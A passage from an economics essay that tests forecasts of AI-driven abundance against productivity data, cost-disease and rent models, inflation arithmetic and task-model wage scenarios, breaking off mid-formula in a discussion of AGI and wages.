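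Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. In their survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, AI had raised productivity, most of all in finance and highly skilled services, and the executives expected larger gains in 2026. But much of the gain comes from revenue per unit of labor and capital, which can rise when a firm wins customers from a rival, without adding to what the country produces. Firm surveys can also understate the gains, because they leave out companies that do not exist yet.

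### From a faster task to GDP

Simple arithmetic connects these levels. Suppose AI speeds up tasks that take 12 percent of all working time and saves a third of the time on each.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved if everyone uses AI | 12% × 1/3 | 4.0% |
| Only 45% of workers use it | 4.0% × 0.45 | 1.8% |
| Checking takes a quarter of the saving | 1.8% × 0.75 | 1.4% |
| Effect on output with the same machines and buildings | 1.4% × 0.53 | 0.7% |

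The adoption figure comes from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, a national survey. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2 percent of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. The quarter for checking comes from the scientists and may be too high or too low for other people. The last step uses the labor share, which is about 53 percent of output in US nonfarm businesses. Making workers 1.4 percent more effective adds less than 1.4 percent to output because output also depends on equipment, which has not changed. Firms may later buy more equipment for their more productive workers, which would move the gain closer to the full 1.4 percent.

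Nordqvist's article provides figures for checking the example. The tracker estimates that people spend 6.3 percent of all work hours using generative AI and save 2.2 percent of all work hours. So work that now takes 6.3 hours with AI would have taken about 8.5 without it, a saving of roughly a quarter. Multiplying the 2.2 percent by the labor share gives an output gain of about 1.2 percent, which is less than six months of growth at 2.5 percent a year.

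The 12 percent in the first line of the table has to be a share of working time, which is easy to get wrong. If the tasks are 12 percent of the items on a list but take only 5 percent of the hours, the first saving is 1.7 percent instead of 4 percent.

If AI did the tasks in the example instantly and for free, people would save 12 percent of their time and produce about 14 percent more per hour. Saving a third of the time on every task in the economy would raise output per hour by only 50 percent. For the test promise to come true, output must grow by 170 percent. If all of that growth had to come from AI's time savings, AI would have to save about 63 percent of the time spent on all work. Ordinary growth will supply some of it, but current savings would have to grow many times over to supply the rest. Musk's forecast assumes that machines will take over whole jobs.

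This arithmetic can be too pessimistic, though, because it assumes a fixed list of tasks and so leaves out work that people could not do before, like the tasks beyond the German apprentices' training. It also assumes a one-time gain. If AI helps scientists make discoveries faster, the economy could gain a little more every year, and those gains could eventually add up to far more than any saving in office hours.

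### The national figures

US nonfarm business productivity, or output per hour, rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's first estimate was 3.6 percent. Over the whole year, productivity rose 2.4 percent, compared with 2.1 percent in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which used the earlier data.

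Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year. That is well above the 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, but close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

The official figures don't separate out AI's part, so people who credit AI with the speedup have to rely on other evidence. Productivity is now about 5.5 percent higher than it would have been at the old growth rate. If workers had turned every hour that the tracker counts as saved into output, AI would account for about two-fifths of that gain. Using the executives' estimate of 0.29 percent, it would account for only a twentieth. Neither share includes the AI industry's own output or the boom in building data centers.

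Most of the improvement therefore probably has other causes. The faster growth also began three years before ChatGPT's release. Yotzov and colleagues note that Americans have started far more businesses since 2021 than before the pandemic. This may be one of the causes, since new firms often bring new methods.

Economists' forecasts for the coming decade are even further apart. Yotzov and colleagues contrast Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add at most 0.66 percent to total factor productivity over ten years with Briggs and Kodnani's estimate at Goldman Sachs that generative AI could raise annual labor productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points. The two measures differ, but that explains little of the gap. At 2.5 percent annual growth, the test promise would take 40 years to meet. Adding Acemoglu's estimate shortens that to about 39 years, the US executives' expectations to 31 if their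 pace lasted, and the Goldman Sachs figure to 25, all well past 2036.

Factory productivity may be the most important measure of whether AI can make goods plentiful. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 percent over the past year and has risen by only 0.3 percent a year since late 2019. At that rate, it would take about 230 years to double. Most of AI's gains so far have come from office software, which has done little for factories, and factories do not yet have many of the robots that would do more.

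### What GDP misses

GDP counts what people pay for. Suppose a woman who used to pay a lawyer $300 to draft a letter now gets one from a free chatbot. She has her letter and $300 to spend on something else, but the only change in GDP is the $300 the lawyer no longer earns. If she could never have afforded the lawyer, GDP doesn't change, although she is better off.

USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) reports Census Bureau data from June 2025. More than half of US adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months. About 4.5 percent of adults, or 12 million people, said they had used it instead of hiring someone. If each of them saved $300 a year, the total would be $3.6 billion, or about 0.01 percent of GDP. For the total to reach 1 percent of GDP, each would have to save nearly $27,000 a year.

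The larger omission is probably the free use that replaces no purchase, such as looking up a symptom or getting help with homework. Free AI would have to be worth an average of about $1,200 a year per adult to equal 1 percent of GDP. Some people would surely pay that much rather than lose it, while others would pay nothing. If the average were that high, AI's benefits could be noticeably larger than the productivity statistics suggest. But that would do little for the test promise, because a government can't tax the value people get from a free chatbot and send them the proceeds.

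GDP can also make AI look less productive than it is while firms are still learning to use it. The hours staff spend on training and reorganizing their work count as hours worked, but the better methods that result don't count as output until the firm sells more.

### Two readings of the small effects

One explanation for these small numbers is that AI's effect is modest. It speeds up some steps, but the slower steps limit the overall gain, and people spend part of the time saved checking its output. The software firms Chen and Stratton studied fit this explanation well, because they use the best AI tools in an industry that suits them and still don't finish noticeably more work. Danish pay records up to 2024 also show almost no effect on earnings.

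The other explanation is that a large effect has only begun. Executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, so it would be surprising if it had already transformed their firms. The share of US workers using AI rose from 40.7 percent in November 2025 to 45.2 percent six months later. In METR's studies, AI first slowed programmers down, then probably sped them up within about a year. Most of the data also come from before the autumn of 2026, and firms have had little time to reorganize around the newest models. The long delays before electricity and computers raised productivity suggest that reorganizing could take years. But this explanation, like a promise without a date, needs a test that it could fail.

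The US executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity by about 2.25 percent by the end of 2028. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat the survey twice a year from 2026 on, so this forecast can be checked. If the executives look back at the end of 2028 and report another 0.3 percent, the case for a modest effect will be much stronger.

Chen and Stratton's measure of finished software could give an answer sooner. If AI's large effect has only begun, the number of completed features should start to catch up with the amount of code written as firms learn to review it faster. If it doesn't catch up after another year or two of better tools, the bottleneck is probably not temporary.

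Comparing industries can also help rule out some other explanations for faster growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes annual figures for each industry in *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries*. If AI is causing the speedup, productivity should accelerate most in information, finance and professional services, where workers use AI most, and least in hotels, restaurants and construction. A similar acceleration in every industry would point to some other cause.

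National productivity figures will probably be the last place a gain from AI shows up. The US executives' forecast amounts to about 0.75 percentage points of extra growth a year. The latest revision moved the bureau's figure for the past year by 0.3 points, and a recession or a hiring boom could move it by more, so a 0.75-point gain would take several years of data to detect.

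## Find what becomes cheap and what stays scarce

So far AI has raised productivity more in office work than in kitchens or factories. If the gains stay uneven, some things will become very cheap while others cost as much as before, or more, and how well people live will depend largely on the expensive ones. Economists call this cost disease. William Baumol described it in the 1960s using the example of a string quartet, which takes as many players and minutes to perform as it ever did.

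### A town that cooks and cares

Suppose the town of cooks also looks after its elderly. Of its 100 workers, 50 cook and 50 give care. They all earn $30 an hour, and wages are the only cost. A cook makes five meals an hour, so a meal costs $6, while an hour of care costs $30. The town produces 500,000 meals and 100,000 hours of care a year, and spends half its money on each.

AI then makes the cooks ten times as productive but doesn't change the carers' work. Kitchens compete for cooks, whose pay doubles to $60 an hour. The care homes have to match that pay or lose their staff, so an hour of care costs $60 too. A meal now costs $1.20, so an hour of care costs as much as 50 meals, up from 5.

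If people still want five meals with every hour of care, about 41 cooks have to become carers. The town then gets 82 percent more of both, which is a large gain but far short of tenfold, and care now takes 91 percent of its spending. Even if cooking needed no workers, all 100 would be carers and the town would have only twice the meals and care it started with.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls such slow steps weak links and argues that growth won't speed up until machines have taken over the vast majority of them. The historical record gives this some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the growth came from using machines for more tasks, and much less from improving machines at tasks they already did. An AI that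 becomes brilliant at a few things may therefore add less to growth than one that becomes adequate at many.

Cost disease has limits. Recordings replaced the live quartet for most listeners, and Coey (2025) argues that a high price gives inventors a strong reason to look for substitutes of this kind. Cost disease also depends on rising wages, which may not happen. Vincent explains in *You Don't Understand the 'Chart of the Century'* that care gets more expensive because workers can leave for better pay elsewhere. If robots put cooks out of work, the cooks will compete for care jobs, and care could become cheaper because carers earn less.

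### A household with free groceries

The same limit applies to a family budget. The average US household spent $81,905 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026). Suppose AI makes everything in this table free.

| Item | Spending in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Groceries | $6,491 |
| Vehicles | $5,023 |
| Entertainment | $4,084 |
| Furnishings and equipment | $2,355 |
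| Clothing | $2,010 |
| Education | $1,583 |
| Personal care, cleaning supplies, reading | $1,944 |
| Medicines and medical supplies | $900 |
| Total | $24,390 |

That list is generous, since it includes cars and college, and it comes to 30 percent of spending. The household can now live as before on 70 percent of its old budget, so its purchasing power rises by 43 percent (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). It rises no further because the household still has to pay for the other 70 percent, including $17,626 for shelter, $4,931 for utilities and other household fuels and services, $4,310 for health insurance and $4,142 for eating out.

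If a share s of a household's spending becomes free, its purchasing power multiplies by 1 ÷ (1 − s). Musk has said that Tesla's Optimus robots could raise output by a factor of 10 to 100, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots*. For a household to become ten times as well off through free goods alone, 90 percent of its spending would have to become free. But housing, including utilities and furniture, accounts for 33.9 percent of spending. If everything except housing were free, purchasing power would only about triple.

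Higher prices for the other 70 percent can also offset much of the gain. If shelter costs doubled while the items in the table became free, purchasing power would rise by only 9 percent. Spending on shelter rose 8 percent in 2025, while consumer prices rose 2.6 percent. Some of that increase may come from people moving to bigger or better homes rather than from higher rents. Still, food and housing together now take nearly half of the average budget, the biggest share in 15 years (Hong, 2026, *Americans now spend nearly half of their budgets on food and housing*).

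The 43 percent gain depends on what counts as spending. The Bureau's total includes $10,175 for personal insurance and pensions, much of which is saving. Without it, the free items make up 34 percent of the budget and the gain is 52 percent. The calculation also ignores the benefit of using more of what has become free. A family that could never afford a piano teacher would gain from a free one, even though its old budget included no lessons.

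### What happens to the money people save

Whether rents rise when other things get cheap depends on what people do with the money they save. Song (2026) works this out in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, using a theoretical economy with three goods. Machines make the first, such as meals. The second, such as land in a good location, is in fixed supply, and its owners receive rent. The third is a general resource, such as working time, that people can either use directly, by looking after someone, or put into the machines, by running kitchen robots.

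1. Automation lowers the price of a meal.
2. People respond by buying more meals, so the resources that go into meals may fall or rise.
3. Whatever resources the kitchens don't need, people use directly.
4. People spend a fixed amount on land for every dollar's worth of the resource they use directly. (This is an assumption about their tastes.)

Together these steps give

R = k(T − E)

where R is the total rent on land, T is the total amount of the resource, E is spending on automated goods, and k is the fixed ratio in step 4. In a town with $10 million of the resource, $4 million of spending on meals and k equal to 1, rent is $6 million. Now the kitchens become ten times as productive and the price of a meal falls by 90 percent.

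| How many meals people now buy | Spending on meals | Total rent |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | $0.8 million | $9.2 million |
| Ten times as many | $4 million | $6 million |
| Fifteen times as many | $6 million | $4 million |

Rents rise only in the first case, where automation still frees resources after people have responded to the lower price. In the last case, people buy so much more that the kitchens use more of the town's resources than before, which leaves less to bid for land. Song therefore calls a good abundant only if total spending on it shrinks toward nothing, however low its price.

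Which case applies depends on how fast the value of another meal falls as people get more of them. If doubling the number of meals cuts that value by more than half, people will buy less than twice as many when the price halves, and rents will rise. If doubling cuts the value exactly in half, rents don't change. If it cuts the value by less than half, people spend more on meals than before and rents fall. Economists call this rate of decline the curvature of marginal utility, where marginal utility is the value of one more unit.

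Food has behaved like the first case: Americans eat more than they did in 1900 but spend a smaller share of their income on it. Computing did too for decades, as the number of transistors grew perhaps a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing fell. But in a June 2026 interview, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, costs more to rent now than three years ago because smarter models have made each chip more useful.

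Song explains both patterns. The rent on chips falls toward zero if better software lets a fixed stock of chips do everything people want, but it lasts if demand keeps reaching the limit of what the chips can handle. Owning chips could therefore bring in almost no income or a great deal.

All of this is theory, and Song's only numbers come from simulated economies. In one with 10 units of the resource per person, machines become 100,000 times as productive, and the price of the scarce good rises by 7.1 or falls by 3.7 depending only on curvature. Song used AI tools extensively and leaves a final check of the proofs to people, but the rent identity takes only a few lines of simple algebra. Its assumptions are more doubtful, because towns can build upward when rents rise, a dominant firm can keep prices well above cost, and people may not spend on housing in a fixed ratio to anything.

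### Would the checks cause inflation?

In April 2026 Musk wrote that his checks would cause no inflation because AI and robots would produce goods and services "far in excess of the increase in the money ...". eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* (2026) quotes the post. The usual way to test such a claim is the money equation,

MV = PY

where M is the amount of money, V is how many times a year people spend each dollar, P is the average price and Y is real output. If V stays the same and output grows faster than money, average prices have to fall. Musk is right about that.

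He is less convincing about how fast money would grow. In late 2025 he said "you simply won't be able to increase the money supply as fast" as output (Fortune, 2025). But a government can create money as fast as it likes. Suppose the money supply is $23 trillion in a $32 trillion economy, so people spend each dollar about 1.4 times a year. Paying for the test promise with new money would add $17.2 trillion, or 75 percent, to the money supply in the first year. The table shows how much new money would leave average prices unchanged.

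| Output growth | New money in the first year | Per adult | Share of the test promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $0.6 trillion | $2,100 | 3% |
| 10% | $2.3 trillion | $8,600 | 13% |
| 15% | $3.5 trillion | $12,800 | 20% |
| 75% | $17.2 trillion | $64,064 | 100% |

The amount grows with the economy. At 10 percent growth a year, new money alone could cover the whole promise after about 21 years. Banks also create money when they lend, so the government could not use all of it. Sanjeev Sanyal, a former economic adviser to India's finance ministry, replied to Musk that output would not grow faster than money and demand, Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses* reports. He gave no figures, but the arithmetic supports him unless growth is extraordinary.

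Musk could easily avoid this problem by paying for the checks with taxes, which move existing money from one person to another and leave M unchanged. Widerquist, a basic-income scholar, expects the government will eventually need to tax wealthier people anyway, to limit their spending while recipients spend more.

Even if average prices stay flat, some prices can rise a lot. Suppose everything in the household table falls to half its price while shelter costs rise 70 percent. The average household would save about $12,200 on the items in the table and pay about $12,300 more for shelter, so its cost of living would barely change and Musk's forecast of no inflation would be correct. A retired couple who own their house outright would be much better off. But a renter who spends $50,000 a year, with $20,000 going to rent and $15,000 to items that halved in price, would save $7,500 and pay $14,000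 more in rent, so she could no longer afford the life she had.

Peter Earle argues in The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* that AI won't make land in Tokyo or Manhattan more abundant. Dramé (2026), in *What Would Henry George Say?*, accepts Musk's argument for goods whose supply can expand but not for land. Dramé thinks the case for cash payments still holds, but that the scarcity of land adds the problem of keeping landlords from collecting them. Henry George, the nineteenth-century economist of the title, wanted to pay citizens a dividend out of rising land values.

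The effect of the checks on rents depends on who pays for them. In Song's model, a dollar moved from one person to another raises the price of land only if the recipient would spend more of it on land than the payer would. If renters spend 35 cents of an extra dollar on housing and the taxpayers who fund the checks would have spent 15, each dollar adds 20 cents to the demand for housing. If the taxpayers would have spent more than the renters, rents could fall.

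Two studies of AI's effect on prices so far point in opposite directions. Abo-Zaid (2026) estimates that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US inflation between 2007 and 2025. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels find that industries that use AI more intensively charge lower prices, partly because they spend less on labor and materials. Both could be right, because Abo-Zaid's measure of AI includes investment and data-center activity, and a construction boom raises demand before the new equipment produces anything.

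### Would people still do the work that machines can't?

*Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a "Universal High Income"*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, accepts that AI will push prices down but denies that it will cause mass unemployment, since more people have jobs than ever after three centuries of mechanization. When AI took over much of translation, for example, prices fell, customers bought more of it, and many translators specialized or used AI themselves. It argues that a high income would cause the joblessness it is supposed to cure, because people who receive unconditional cash tend to work less, and some stop working if the payment is large enough.

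The best reply, which Widerquist stresses, is that recipients keep the money when they take a job. With the test promise, a service worker earning the median of $42,172 would have $106,236 before tax, compared with $64,064 if she stayed at home. Unlike the check, many existing benefits shrink as people earn more, which discourages work.

That answers only part of the objection. Someone who already has $64,064 has less need of another $42,172, particularly from a hard job, and higher taxes to fund the checks would shrink what she keeps. The timing of the checks therefore matters. If machines already do nearly all the work, it hardly matters that people work less. But if large checks come while the town still depends on its 91 carers, and ten of them quit, the town loses 11 percent of its care. The care homes will then have to raise pay to win them back, and raise prices to cover it.

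### Robots, energy and housing

A cheap robot that could cook, nurse and build would reduce scarcity more than any other invention, but for now such robots are scarce. *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Tesla's Optimus robot has had several production delays, although Musk wants it to supply 80 percent of the company's value. If robots eventually build other robots, their price could fall quickly, for the reasons given in Trammell and Korinek's growth models.

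Energy also looks like a temporary bottleneck. The average household spends about 9 percent of its budget on utilities, gasoline and related services, and data centers compete with households for electricity. But people can build more solar panels and power lines, and robots could help. Cheap energy is plausible over decades but much less so by 2036, because grids take years to build.

Housing is harder, because the price of a home covers both the building and the land. Suppose a house costs $400,000, half for the structure and half for the land. Robots that halve construction costs save the buyer $100,000. But if buyers use their savings to outbid each other and the price of the land rises by 50 percent, the house costs $400,000 again. Building ten apartments on the plot would spread the cost of the land, so cities that allow it would gain far more from cheap construction. Some people may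 also move somewhere cheaper if they no longer need to live near a job.

Musk told a skeptic on X in April that "everyone can have a penthouse if they want". Robots might well give everyone a large, beautiful apartment, but a penthouse is on the top floor, and people pay mostly for the view, the address and the fact that few others have one. Economists call such things positional goods. Making more of them doesn't satisfy the demand, because part of their value comes from most people not having them.

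### Things people want from a person

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks human attention will stay scarce. His *What will be scarce?* defines a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. Its opening example is Starbucks, which automated more and more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store.

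He also has evidence from experiments. In one, people's willingness to pay for a product roughly doubled when they learned that others, chosen at random, would not be able to get it. In another, people bid real money for art prints. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print but just 21 percent to one made by AI. The bidders seem to have assumed that AI could always make another. Art prints are a favorable case for his argument, though, and the results are weak evidence about services such as dentistry.

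Imas's larger argument is that people buy different things as they get richer, so if AI makes them richer, they may spend much of the gain on other people's time. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and under 2 percent do now. In a 2021 study, the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attributed over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes, and only about a quarter to changes in relative prices, the part that cost disease explains. Teaching, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. Imas accepts that labor's share of national income may still fall.

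Philip Trammell, who wrote the growth review with Korinek, doubts that people will turn to human services on a large scale as they get richer. He imagines an economist in Mongolia several centuries ago, when people had horses, yogurt, yurts and singers. The economist might have predicted that once machines supplied plenty of the first three, everyone would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead people invented thousands of other things to buy, and the share of their money they spend on singers is still close to zero. Trammell expects AI to invent new goods fast enough that people will again spend their money on those instead.

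His objection is strongest for performers. A patient might let software do all the paperwork and most of the diagnosis but still want a doctor to explain the result, a job Imas also counts as relational. Explaining it would take very little of the doctor's time, so a preference for human contact could survive everywhere and still support few jobs.

The two economists agree that existing data can't settle the question. Imas wants researchers to offer people two versions of the same service, one in which a person does a single task and one in which machines do everything, and measure how much more people would pay for the first. The researchers would need to repeat this for many jobs, because people may want a human nurse but not care who does their taxes.

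## Work out whether wages or owners would gain

Even if Imas is right that people will keep paying for human work, workers may receive only a small part of what the economy produces. Most people get their share of the country's income as wages, so judging a promise of broad abundance means working out how much of any gain would reach people as pay and how much would go to the owners of machines.

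Economists mostly study this question with a task model. In the model, work is a long list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or chopping onions, and firms automate a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker.

### When a machine takes over a task

In the town that makes only meals, a meal sells for $10, of which $6 goes to workers and $4 to the owners of the kitchens. Suppose every meal needs the same mix of tasks, and that 12 of the 100 workers do the ordering and bookkeeping. Their work costs 72 cents a meal. An AI system can do it for 46 cents, so the kitchens switch to AI and the 12 lose their jobs. A meal now costs $9.74 to make.

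If investors can build more kitchens at the usual cost, they will, because a meal still sells for $10. The new kitchens hire the 12 bookkeepers as cooks and compete with the old kitchens for staff, which raises pay until a meal costs $10 to make again. By then the town makes 1.14 million meals a year instead of a million, and pay has risen by about 5 percent, to nearly $63,000, so workers receive the whole 26 cents saved on each meal.

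If nobody can build a kitchen, the town needs only 88 workers. The other 12 offer to work for less, and pay falls, say by 10 percent to $54,000. The town makes as many meals as before, but total wages drop from $6 million to $4.75 million, and the income of those who own the kitchens and the AI rises from $4 million to $5.25 million.

Real economies are somewhere in between. Firms can add machines, but adding many quickly is expensive, so for a while the owners of existing machines can charge more.

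The size of the saving matters too. If the AI did the bookkeeping for 71 cents, the kitchens would still use it and the 12 would still lose their jobs, but the town would gain only a cent a meal. Acemoglu and the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo call automation that saves so little "so-so automation". AI that is far better than people at a task can therefore be better for wages than AI that is barely good enough.

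Even when investors can build all the kitchens they want, the labor share falls from 60 to 55 percent, but every worker earns more. So a falling labor share doesn't necessarily mean falling wages.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) apply a task model to the whole US economy in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, published the paper. An AI company gains if people believe that AI will be powerful, so the most dramatic results should be treated with care. But the study also finds that workers might get almost none of the gains, a result that is unlikely to help sell AI. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the task model will also inform the policies that the company proposes. Korinek and colleagues say that the views are their own and that they used Claude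 for research and writing. Acemoglu and other outside economists commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse it.

The model has two groups of workers. Cognitive workers, about 62 percent of the total, have management, professional, sales and office jobs. AI can do some of their tasks. It does not affect the tasks of everyone else, such as cooks, electricians and drivers. Each scenario is based on assumptions about what AI will be doing at the start of 2030.

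| Assumed for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of those tasks that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The model then gives these results. It compares GDP and pay with what they would have been in 2030 without AI.

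| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay of cognitive workers | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay of other workers | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
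| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic won't say which is most likely. "These scenarios are not predetermined," Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist and co-author, says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so current data can't rule any of them out.

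The extreme scenario is far from what most economists expect. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the typical economist forecast growth of 3.3 percent a year in the late 2020s even if AI progress is rapid. Korinek and colleagues assume, without arguing for it, that AI will be doing 30 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030, and work out what would follow.

They also asked 10,980 US adults in August 2026 what they expect of AI and ran the answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment at 4.6 percent. Only 3,259 people answered all the questions needed for the model, and they disagreed widely. Their answers are evidence of what the public expects but only weak evidence of what will happen.

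### Who gets the extra income

In the extreme scenario, the economy is about a third larger than it would have been without AI, and workers as a group get almost none of the increase.

1. Without AI, workers receive 0.60 and owners 0.40.
2. With AI, workers receive 0.45 × 1.32, which is about 0.60.
3. Owners receive 0.55 × 1.32, which is about 0.73, or 81 percent more than before.

Anthropic puts GDP in this scenario at $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices, which implies about $33.5 trillion without AI. Workers would earn roughly $20 trillion either way. Capital income would rise from about $13.4 trillion to $24.3 trillion.

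The average wage can give a rosier impression of the same model's results. It is 9.7 percent higher in the extreme scenario, but total pay rises by only 0.5 percent, because the average covers only people who have jobs and far fewer people do.

Cognitive workers as a group would earn 31 percent less, because of lower wages and fewer jobs. Other workers would earn more by nearly the same amount. Anthropic gives the example of construction, where firms could start more projects, and would need more builders, if AI sped up designs and permits. If these changes were applied to today's median pay, ignoring ordinary growth, a service worker's pay would rise from $42,172 a year to about $56,300. The pay of a manager or professional who kept her job would fall from $86,892 to about $76,900.

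Whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust. In the main version of the extreme scenario, the gap between their actual wage and the wage at which they could all find work halves every year. If wages adjusted at once, cognitive workers' pay would fall by 42 percent and 2.6 percent of them would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, those with jobs would earn 2.8 percent more than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. As a group they lose heavily in either case, so low unemployment wouldn't show that AI had left them unharmed.

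Korinek and colleagues estimate that making up the cognitive workers' loss would cost about 9 percent of GDP, a figure readers can work out from the results.

1. Cognitive workers earn 62.4 percent of all wages, and wages are 60 percent of GDP without AI, so their pay is 37.4 percent of it.
2. They lose 31 percent of that, which is 11.6 percent of GDP without AI.
3. GDP in the extreme scenario is 1.32 times as large, so the loss is about 9 percent of it.

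That is roughly what Social Security and Medicare cost together, and it would still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off than without AI. So the economy could afford to compensate the losers. But Korinek and colleagues point out that transfers on this scale have no precedent as a response to technological change. When Chinese imports eliminated factory jobs in parts of the US, most of those who lost out were never compensated.

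The test promise would cost far more, at $17.2 trillion, or about 39 percent of GDP in the extreme scenario. Even if the Treasury took all the extra capital income, it would cover less than two-thirds of that cost. If growth continued at 15.4 percent, the economy would reach 2.7 times its present size around 2034, two years before Musk's date. So in this scenario, the claim about output could come true on time even though workers as a group had gained almost nothing by 2030.

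### How quickly firms can add machines

As in the town of cooks, wages depend on how easily firms can add capital. Korinek and colleagues measure this by how much more capital becomes available when the rent on it rises by 1 percent. The table shows the extreme scenario under four assumptions.

| Extra capital when rents rise by 1% | GDP | Average pay | Yearly return to owners | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
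| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 10.3% | 41.2% |
| 3% (main version) | +32.4% | +9.7% | 8.3% | 45.2% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% | 7.5% | 46.9% |
| As much as firms want at the usual rent | +43.3% | +30.1% | 6.5% | 49.1% |

The labor share falls by 11 to 19 percentage points in every row, while the change in average pay ranges from a 9 percent loss to a 30 percent gain. The labor share alone therefore doesn't show whether workers' pay would rise or fall, which matters more to them.

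The main version uses 3 percent, which is half of a published long-run estimate but more than saving at historical rates would supply in five years. Korinek and colleagues justify it by noting that AI runs mostly on computers, which investors around the world finance and builders can install in a year or two. That seems reasonable for chips but less convincing for the power plants needed to run them, and the economists in the Karger survey expected shortages of both. If they are right, pay will do worse than in the main version until supply catches up.

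The outcome is particularly bad if AI spreads as it does in the substantial scenario and saves as much on each task, but mostly replaces people and creates no new tasks for them, while capital is slow to arrive. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher, but a transfer that restored the cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of that increase. Because workers' total pay falls, the owners gain more than the whole increase in GDP, and the transfer would take about half of their gain.

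### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is robots. Its AI can do only cognitive work, which is the main reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. The 34 percent raise for cooks and electricians depends on this limit, because they gain by doing work that AI can't do. Musk's forecast depends on robots that can do that work too. Cooks would then face the same competition as office workers, and office workers who lost their jobs would have no safer occupation to move into.

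Other omissions may make the results too optimistic. In the model, a displaced worker who finds a job in the other group immediately earns that group's full wage, but studies find that people who lose a job and find another typically earn 10 to 20 percent less than before. The model also leaves out the drop in demand when unemployed people spend less, which can put other people out of work.

The model probably makes growth look too slow because of how it treats research. In the extreme scenario, AI adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of useful ideas by 2030, and new ideas never help automate anything further. Several reviewers thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Others doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI will shrink at all, and some saw the extreme scenario as closer to a thought experiment. Anthropic lists these criticisms as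 still open.

Dividing workers into cognitive workers and everyone else is also crude, because AI could raise some cognitive workers' pay and lower others'. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers by what they do in relation to AI. By its account, pay falls for people whom AI can replace, such as routine coders and translators. It rises in line with GDP for people who use AI but don't compete with it, such as nurses and teachers. It rises faster than GDP for the engineers and researchers who build AI, because the AI industry competes with other employers to hire them.

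Jackson and Kanik find that if a single firm controls AI, it charges more and sells less. Fewer workers lose out, but the economy also gains less, which leaves less for a government to share. Their model can't show how much goes to owners in general, because people make everything in it, including the AI, and all income is pay unless there is a monopoly.

### When machines can do everything

Each of the 2030 scenarios leaves a lot of work that only people can do. If no such work is left in the long run, one economist expects wages to hold up and another expects them to collapse, but both expect nearly all income to go to owners.

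In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) imagines a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do all valuable work with enough computing power. This includes physical work, since computers can control machines. He assumes computing power grows without limit. Restrepo has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

Some work, such as producing food and energy, is what he calls a bottleneck, because the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Computers end up doing all of this work, since a fixed number of workers would hold everything else back. People may keep some of the rest, such as crafts, hospitality and live performance. Output then becomes

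Y = A(Q + H)

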